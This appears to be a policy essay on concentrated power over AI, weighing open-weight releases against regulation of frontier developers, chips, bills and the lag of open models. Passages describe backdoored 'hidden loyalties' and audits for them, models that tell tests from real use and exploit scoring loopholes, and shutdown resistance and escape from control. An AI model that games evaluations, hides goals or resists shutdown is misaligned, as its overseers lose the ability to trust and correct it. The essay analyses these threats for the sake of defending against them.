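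Some signatories also want influence over the people who build on open models. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect start-ups and researchers around the world to build on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify. They expect whichever models these builders choose to become infrastructure for the rest of AI, and they want those models to be American. If they are right, a developer that publishes its weights gives up the power to cut users off but can increase its influence over what those users build.

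### Whom a kill switch stops

Amodei's main objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. Krikorian answers that a company's power to revoke access comes from the contract for its paid interface, so it applies only to that company's customers. He argues that the people Amodei fears were never customers. They can use the two million open models already on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop. Most of the developers publishing the best open weights, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are also largely beyond the US government's reach.

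He is too quick to say that attackers are never customers, since criminals can open accounts too. AI Frontiers argues for open models but accepts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and access limits measurably reduce several risks, and that the companies can suspend users such as China's army. Revoking access can therefore stop an attacker for whom no open model is good enough.

As open models improve, fewer attackers are in that position, and eventually the switch works mainly against law-abiding customers who have built their work on the closed model. Krikorian's argument is therefore weakest for abilities that only the newest closed models have. It is strongest for abilities that people can already download, because a company that can revoke access to these still has a good deal of power over its customers but offers the public little protection.

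Krikorian also sees a problem that open weights don't solve. He thinks power is moving from the model to the "harness", the software around it that controls what the model can see, remember and do. With different harnesses, the same open model could run a nurse-advice line or a telephone scam. He compares businesses to farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software. A business might run an open model and still find it hard to leave a closed harness that holds years of its records. He advises developers to use open harnesses, store the accumulated information in a portable format, and keep a second, open model ready in case they need to switch.

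### Public institutions and small languages

A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, puts less weight on business customers and treats decentralising power over AI as a policy goal in its own right, comparable to breaking up monopolies. The intended beneficiaries are schools, libraries, universities and local councils, which may otherwise have to accept whatever a few companies offer.

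According to the essay, few organisations can afford to train a new model, but adapting an existing one can cost far less, so publishing weights lets many more people help develop AI. Open models can also serve people whom the largest companies neglect. More than 1,000 researchers worked together on BLOOM, an open model released in 2022 that works in 46 languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, uses open-source technology to build AI that its people control and that helps preserve their language and knowledge.

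Chatham House, like Howard, warns that licensing developers could leave the field to major companies. It expects more from the state than the July letter does, and wants public money for research institutions and supercomputing centres, which are among the few organisations that can compete with the largest AI companies on computing and research funding. Public funding addresses a weakness in the purely commercial case. The essay observes that customers already pay a few AI providers, and indirectly even fewer cloud companies. Publishing weights can give a library a choice of model, but it may still have to rent computers from one of the same few companies.

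### How capable the open models should be

Openness advocates disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models. Howard takes the strong position that they should, and an article in AI Frontiers argues for openness at the frontier by default. The article criticises what it considers an unspoken agreement in the industry to publish older or weaker models and keep the best ones closed. Its example is GPT-OSS, the first open language model OpenAI had released in about five years. OpenAI approved the release partly because GPT-OSS was less capable than its closed models, and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. The article warns that if this pattern continues, people will have to rent the best tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism".

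In the weak version, good open models should exist but can be somewhat behind the frontier. The Manhattan Institute takes this view. It wants the leading American labs to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests, and accepts that the labs will keep their most advanced systems closed. The July letter asks for no more than the weak version, though Huang, for one, also wants open models at the frontier. Krikorian advises keeping an open model in reserve, which only has to be good enough to take over the work. Chatham House also asks for workable alternatives rather than the publication of every leading model.

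The weak version does a lot to limit market dominance. An airline that wants an assistant to rebook passengers probably doesn't need the best model in the world, and a cheap open model limits what any supplier can charge it. The weak version does much less about exclusive access. If a few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking or research, others won't be able to restrain them with last year's model. The strong version would narrow that gap, but only once the weights were published, after the developer had already used the model internally.

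For now, open models are fairly close behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A hospital may hardly notice such a delay, but it would matter far more if automated research began to compress several years of progress into the same few months.

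### When a company stops publishing

Both versions need somebody to publish the weights, and companies have repeatedly changed their minds about doing it. OpenAI made openness part of its identity at its founding, but said in 2023 that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. Chatham House recounts that the French company Mistral launched in 2023 as an open-source lab, then withheld the weights of its Mistral Large model early the next year. But by 2026, Krikorian listed Mistral among the companies that publish leading open weights.

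Meta has moved from something near the strong version of openness to the weak one. It released several generations of its Llama models openly, though with legal limits on their use, and once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny". By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it had delayed the release of Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems. Its later frontier models were closed, but by September 2026 it had published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin gives as an example of a model small enough for a personal device.

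The economics make such reversals likely. When a company publishes its weights, any host can sell the same model. This competition keeps prices low for customers, but it also means the company that paid for the training can't charge much, which gives it a reason to stop publishing. According to AI Frontiers, if progress keeps requiring huge amounts of computing, only companies with another lucrative business may share frontier models freely, "and even then perhaps only for a time".

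Openness advocates can reply that weights can't be withdrawn once they are published. Meta's change of policy didn't remove existing copies of Llama. Developers had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of it by August 2025, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep using them, whereas customers of a closed model lose access when it is discontinued. Another company can also take over as the main publisher. By the same date, Alibaba's Qwen had more modified versions than Llama, about 160,000.

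This is a good reply for someone whose existing system already does its job. It is weaker on competition, because a published model doesn't improve by itself. In the earlier example, an open model worth $80,000 a year to a business prevented the closed supplier from charging more than $30,000. If the closed model improves until it is worth $200,000 and the open one stays the same, the limit rises to $130,000. Old weights guarantee a minimum level of AI that nobody can take away, but it takes new releases to keep pressure on the companies at the frontier. Those releases now depend heavily on a few Chinese developers and on Beijing's willingness to let them publish.

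### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Some American politicians want the government to promote open models at home. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026). According to his office's press release, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers that keep people from using American open models and work with companies and start-ups to remove them. It would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as censorship, poor security and help with chemical or biological weapons, then publish a comparison of their cost and performance with those of American open models.

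The bill supports only models from American developers and excludes companies controlled by countries such as China. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. The newspaper is run by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the bill does treat models differently by country of origin. That makes sense to someone who mainly fears dependence on China, but it could make things worse for someone who mainly fears a market with too few suppliers. Chinese developers are some of the most useful competitors in that market, and the bill discourages people from using their models.

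As his office describes it, the bill doesn't oblige any company to publish weights or provide money to train public models. It might persuade more people to use American open models, but Meta or OpenAI could still stop releasing them. The Trump administration has also favoured American open models by reportedly exempting them from its voluntary safety review of frontier systems (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption spares their developers a burden but doesn't require them to keep publishing either.

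A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Other AI bills have moved slowly. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and Evans, a Republican, would have to reintroduce his bill if it has not become law by then.

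## The safety case: regulate frontier developers and computing power

Safety advocates would leave the most capable models with the few companies that can build them and regulate those companies. They think the most dangerous power belongs to whoever trains and runs these systems. A frontier developer has a new model months before anyone else, has the computing power to run a huge number of copies, and decides what the model will refuse to do. Someone who downloads the weights later has none of these advantages.

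The same facts make regulation practical. Frontier developers are few, and they have offices, bank accounts and directors whom a court can summon. They also need chips that they can't easily get elsewhere. A government can inspect such a company, fine it or cut off its supplies, but it can't do much about a million people who each have a copy of a model's weights. If the rules work, they reduce both the risk of accidents and the risk that a company's leaders will abuse their power. For example, if an outside test shows that a model can break into computers, the public learns both that it could cause an accident and what the company's leaders could do with it if they abused their position.

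Advocates of safety regulation accept that few people will control the best AI, and want to make those people answer to others. Their approach therefore works only if the companies can't capture the regulators and the government doesn't want the power for itself.

### Chips as a point of control

Governments can track chips more easily than weights and algorithms, which people can copy for almost nothing. The chip supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A rule that binds a few such companies affects almost everyone who wants to train a frontier model.

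A big training run is hard to hide, as a rough calculation shows. Some laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. Suppose a good AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips working together, along with a building, a cooling system and tens of megawatts of electricity. The suppliers will know that a large project is under way.

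Governments can use this dependence in several ways. Export controls require sellers to get a licence before shipping powerful chips to certain countries, as the US has required for China since October 2022. These controls limit a foreign developer's supply of chips, so the government doesn't have to know what the developer is training. Reporting rules can make cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, which helps regulators find developers who own no chips. If rival countries agreed to limit training, they could let inspectors count their chips and examine records of what ran on them.

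Inspection is the least developed of these. An inspector who has counted the chips still has to find out what they were used for, since the same chip can be used to serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. The inspector would also have to do this without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much blunter control, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Introduced on 25 March, it would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. This would slow the whole industry, but it would also protect companies that already have large data centres, so it could easily make power more concentrated.

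### Size thresholds

Legislators also use compute to decide which developers a law should cover. A company can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training. Developers refine the model for particular tasks, or let it use more computing while it works out an answer. Distillation also saves computing. With these methods, a developer might build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold.

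A legislature could lower the threshold, but then the law would cover more developers of harmless models. It could instead define the covered models by what they can do. This would fit the law's purpose better, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until after training the model.

### Amodei's three measures

Amodei combines chip controls with capability tests. In the post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may be seriously misaligned.

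He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would help with neither. The most dangerous Chinese model might be one that the public never sees, trained in secret for the army and the security ministry. A ban on legitimate American businesses is also unlikely to cover a terrorist. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and proposes three measures instead of a ban.

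Amodei argues that the US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and other ways around the controls. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Since China makes few advanced chips, he concludes that it can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips. With fewer chips, developers beyond the reach of American law would also build fewer dangerous models.

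Distillation weakens that control, so he wants the government to deter companies from doing it on an industrial scale. He thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. He cares much less about whether the resulting model has open weights than about whether an authoritarian state backs the project.

Amodei's third measure is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but he wants the risk of open models to be measured by testing rather than assumed in a rule.

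Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks it might, because a pandemic started with AI would threaten China too. But his chip controls could make that agreement harder to get, because the US would be asking China to cooperate on testing while trying to keep it permanently behind. American and Soviet leaders negotiated arms control during a bitter rivalry, so agreement isn't out of the question, but an offer to relax the chip controls might be one of the few things that would persuade China to admit inspectors.

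### What testing can find

To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators might ask a model to break into a protected computer network or help a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The developer can then decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after such tests, they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

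The same researchers found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in how evaluators score them. A model that behaves well in testing may therefore behave differently in use. Although a bad result is still a good reason to delay release, a good one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

A rule that applies only when a company offers a model to the public can also come too late. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would not stop executives from keeping the best model for themselves. To deal with either problem, regulators need to know what a company is training and how it uses its models internally.

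Outside audits help because a company that wants to launch a product has a reason to judge it leniently. An independent auditor has less reason to do so, at least if the company can't choose or dismiss the auditor. How much auditors find also depends on their access. Those who can see the training data, internal records and code learn far more than those who can only type questions into the model.

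### Rules against using AI to seize power

Forethought starts from the risk that the people in charge of an AI system will want to use it for a coup, which ordinary safety testing mostly leaves out. Its recommendations begin with rules for how AI systems should behave. Developers would put some of these rules in a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, which the developer trains the model to follow. Governments and companies would put others in their contracts.

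Under these rules, AI systems would obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a secret loyalty in another model. No single person would control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could go through several human officers or need approval from several senior officials, and a court could perhaps veto them. Armies would buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers would have to use AI from different developers. Otherwise, if five makers of military robots all used the same model to design them, a hidden loyalty in that model might spread to all their robots.

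The report also considers banning fully autonomous weapons from firing at a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. It suggests a human-controlled off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Writing such rules is difficult because somebody has to interpret them. If the AI follows what the author of a rule intended, the author gets too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it decides for itself, someone may find a loophole that the AI considers reasonable. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, but it recommends testing both the rules and the models on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

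Even a well-written rule may be hard to apply, because planning a coup can look like lobbying, and searching a computer system for flaws looks much the same whether the aim is to fix or exploit them. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records and review them for suspicious patterns over many sessions, taking each employee's job into account.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

A model may have learned to appear to follow every rule while hiding other goals, so Forethought recommends alignment audits to look for them. Auditors would ideally see the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced the data, and a detailed history of changes to that code. These records might show that someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the model even if its answers gave no sign of it. If a company refused to give outsiders full access, an internal team could do the full audit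 while external auditors worked with less. This compromise is weakest against the threat Forethought considers most dangerous, an executive who plants a hidden loyalty, because the internal team works for that executive.

Companies also need security against their own leaders. Most computer security is designed to keep strangers out, but a chief executive can simply ask for access. Forethought suggests requiring permission from several people to use a model without safeguards. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and more than one person would review all the code.

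Forethought also proposes that developers take a digital fingerprint of each finished model. This is a short code, calculated from the model's weights, that changes if anyone alters them. If copies are kept in several safe places, people can later check whether anyone has tampered with the model. The fingerprint won't reveal a loyalty planted during training, so it can only supplement the audit.

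Researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining could remove the safeguards. If every experiment needed five signatures, research would slow down and people would press for exceptions. Forethought shares this worry and wants to develop measures that take researchers little time, because a leader will find it harder to justify removing them. It also wants a team of testers to try to defeat the arrangement by getting hold of an unrestricted model and by planting a secret loyalty.

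### Keeping more than one project

A company's internal rules help less if no comparable developer can check its models. Forethought therefore advises governments not to merge frontier development into a single project unless reducing other risks requires it. A single project couldn't rely on its own AI to audit its models either, since that AI might share any hidden loyalty they have.

If a government does centralise AI development, Forethought prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the resulting models. Legislative committees and courts would oversee the project, ideally together with allied countries, and no official could make the main decisions alone.

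Forethought also wants more people to have access to powerful AI, which brings it closer to openness advocates. It would make most capabilities public, including help with political strategy where that is safe. Hacking abilities would go first to people defending important systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them. If a capability is too dangerous to make public, Forethought recommends giving auditors and legislators from all the main parties access to it, or at least letting them monitor its use.

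### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

These precautions take time to develop, and AI that automates its own research could leave little of it. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from frontier lab employees that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, raises this concern. The employees want the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They want governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

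OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said after the Hugging Face break-in that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fewer employees signed than the headlines suggested. A count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the Google group that includes DeepMind. They included many senior scientists, who are well placed to know how fast the work is going.

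Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the statement is far too soft. He objects that it presents a technology that might wipe out humanity as a good thing that needs some extra care. He also doubts that "security measures" would work against AI that is rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the vague wording because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

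Pacing could limit concentrated power as well as accidents, since runaway research is one of the main ways a leading developer might leave everyone else behind. But it matters who sets the pace. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, argues that democratic institutions should decide, and that they first need information about what companies are training and using internally. Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, points to antitrust problems. An agreement between rivals to produce less is usually called a cartel, and one between a few AI companies could protect their position even if their motives were good.

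The state lawmakers who wrote to the labs on 4 September tried to guard against this. The New York State Assembly letter calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify, and says the framework wouldn't replace government action. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, addresses concentration more directly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 while making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

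### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September 2026, when they unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Sanders's office had presented the plan three weeks earlier, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control.

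The official summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The first definition covers a system that is no better than a person at many things, though many people would use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet this definition.

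The new agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The US would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Casar said the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

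The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The bill's sponsors asked Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterms. Even then it would have to get past President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence."

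Some supporters of a ban consider it the best protection against concentrated power as well as against accidents, because nobody can monopolise a system that doesn't exist. Audits and boards have to keep working for as long as the technology exists, and a sufficiently powerful leader may eventually get rid of them. If the ban works, that leader never has the technology.

Regulation might have to start well before AI reaches superintelligence. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and engineers would free a ruler from depending on them, even if it were no smarter than they are. And if that AI could build more capable AI, a government that waited for superintelligence before regulating might be too late to stop it.

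Critics also worry that enforcing a ban would give governments too much power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that governments already regulate so much that forbidding one kind of research would add little to their power. It compares the ban to the chemical weapons ban and nuclear treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism.

This is a good answer to the claim that any ban leads to tyranny. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring about equality, because the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let five countries keep theirs. A similar arrangement for AI, in which companies had to stop but a military laboratory could continue, would create the exclusive access that Forethought fears. A ban therefore protects against concentrated power only if it binds the governments that enforce it. Keep The Future Human, an essay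 that argues for controllable "tool" AI instead of AI that replaces people, also treats power concentration as a real concern even after a ban.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Existing law is much more modest. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and a few jurisdictions were making some of these practices legal requirements. The European Union has the strongest powers. In the US, California, New York and Illinois (with SB 315) have acted ahead of Congress.

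| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | For systemic risk: test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
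| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on a similar scale to California's | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

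For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million. The European Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The two state laws rely more on publicity, on the theory that a company will take more care if the public can compare its conduct with its promises.

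The EU exempts developers that release a model under a free and open licence from some of the technical documentation that others must prepare. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

California has since gone beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

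AI developers' cooperation with the federal government remains voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

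The accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

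### Whom the rules would restrain

One objection to this approach is that most of the rules deal with accidents and misuse by outsiders. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, for example, includes a model that escapes its developer's control, but it doesn't mention a model that stays under control and helps its developer seize power. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

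Some of the rules would constrain a company's own leaders. California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. An engineer who reports such a risk has legal protection against retaliation, though a report of a secret loyalty might not qualify unless the engineer could connect it to a catastrophe or a breach of the act. In Europe, the Commission could examine the model itself. The accord's board committee might also restrain a chief executive if its members are truly independent, but no law obliges the company to keep the committee. None of the three laws in the table requires either of the measures in Forethought's plan that deal most directly with a dishonest leader: an audit for secret loyalties, and permission from several people before an executive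 can use an unrestricted model.

These rules do much less to restrain a head of state, who controls some of them. The president's officials decide which chips and models need an export licence. In the summer of 2026, besides suspending Anthropic's models, they made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. They may have had good safety reasons, but a government that can decide who uses the best models can also keep them for itself. The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar weakness, because a cabinet department, which normally answers to the president, would enforce it, while the bill's independent experts could only advise.

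Contracts can bind a government without a new law, and Forethought puts some hope in them because an official can't change the terms alone. Anthropic tested this early in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 200 employees at the two companies had backed Anthropic's limits by 27 February, according to Axios's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and the number later approached a thousand.

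Anthropic could refuse, unlike the AI that replaces soldiers in Forethought's scenario. But a refusal by one company achieves little if the government can punish it and buy from a competitor. To restrain a head of state, a law that the president couldn't cancel would have to impose the same limits on every supplier and on the armed forces. Forethought's most useful rules for this purpose divide command of military AI among several people and let a court block an unlawful order. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU contain neither rule.

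## Whether releasing weights spreads power

Publishing weights appeals to people who doubt that a president or a chief executive will obey rules like these, because it doesn't depend on enforcement once enough people have copies of the model. But a copy may not give its owner much power. Closed models may be far better, the owner may not be able to afford the chips to run the open model, and only the original developer may be able to build its successor.

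### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combine the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they measured the lag as the time since the world's best model had last scored no higher than the best open model released by that day.

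The researchers allow for uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the test results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, they count it as having caught up, even though it is probably a little worse. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

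Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap. People who run them often use outside hosts for Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look less capable than it is.

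*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone. It tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The paper also tested models on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

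AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it couldn't break into the next computer or because it lost track of a long task. The real gap may be slightly smaller than the measured one, since the researchers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. But the results don't predict how long open models will take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

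Later tests suggest that the gap in hacking was still wide. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tests. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their results don't prove that the gap widened over the summer. A lag of four to eight months seems like a reasonable guess for released models.

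### How a steady lag can hide a growing lead

The lag in months doesn't measure how much better the closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for that comparison, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, already scored 60.

If closed models improve faster, the same lag leaves open models further behind. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months and open models trail by *L* months. Closed models are then *L/D* doublings ahead, which is a factor of 2^(*L/D*).

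| Months for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 128 times |

This is only an illustration, because capability has no agreed unit and a model 16 times as capable on some scale wouldn't necessarily give its owner 16 times as much power. But it shows that openness advocates could keep the lag at four months and still lose ground.

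The best public evidence on whether this is happening comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If capability used to double every four months and now doubles every two, a developer with a four-month lead is four times as capable as its rival instead of twice as capable.

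METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

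Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or their extra work may run into delays elsewhere, such as waiting for experiments to finish, so a company whose staff feel 12 times as productive may be improving its models only twice as fast.

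The acceleration came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026 and hadn't released any. Epoch and AISI compare released models, so their figures leave out the lead that comes from unreleased ones. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the released version is seven months behind what the company's own researchers have.

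Open developers can use AI to speed up their work too. Moonshot reports on its Kimi site that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that make efficient use of a chip. If open developers speed up as much as the leader, the lag stays the same and the lead grows as in the table. If the leader doubles its pace and open developers don't speed up, the lag grows too, for example from four months to eight after one year.

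### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a chip many data centres use for AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take twenty of them.

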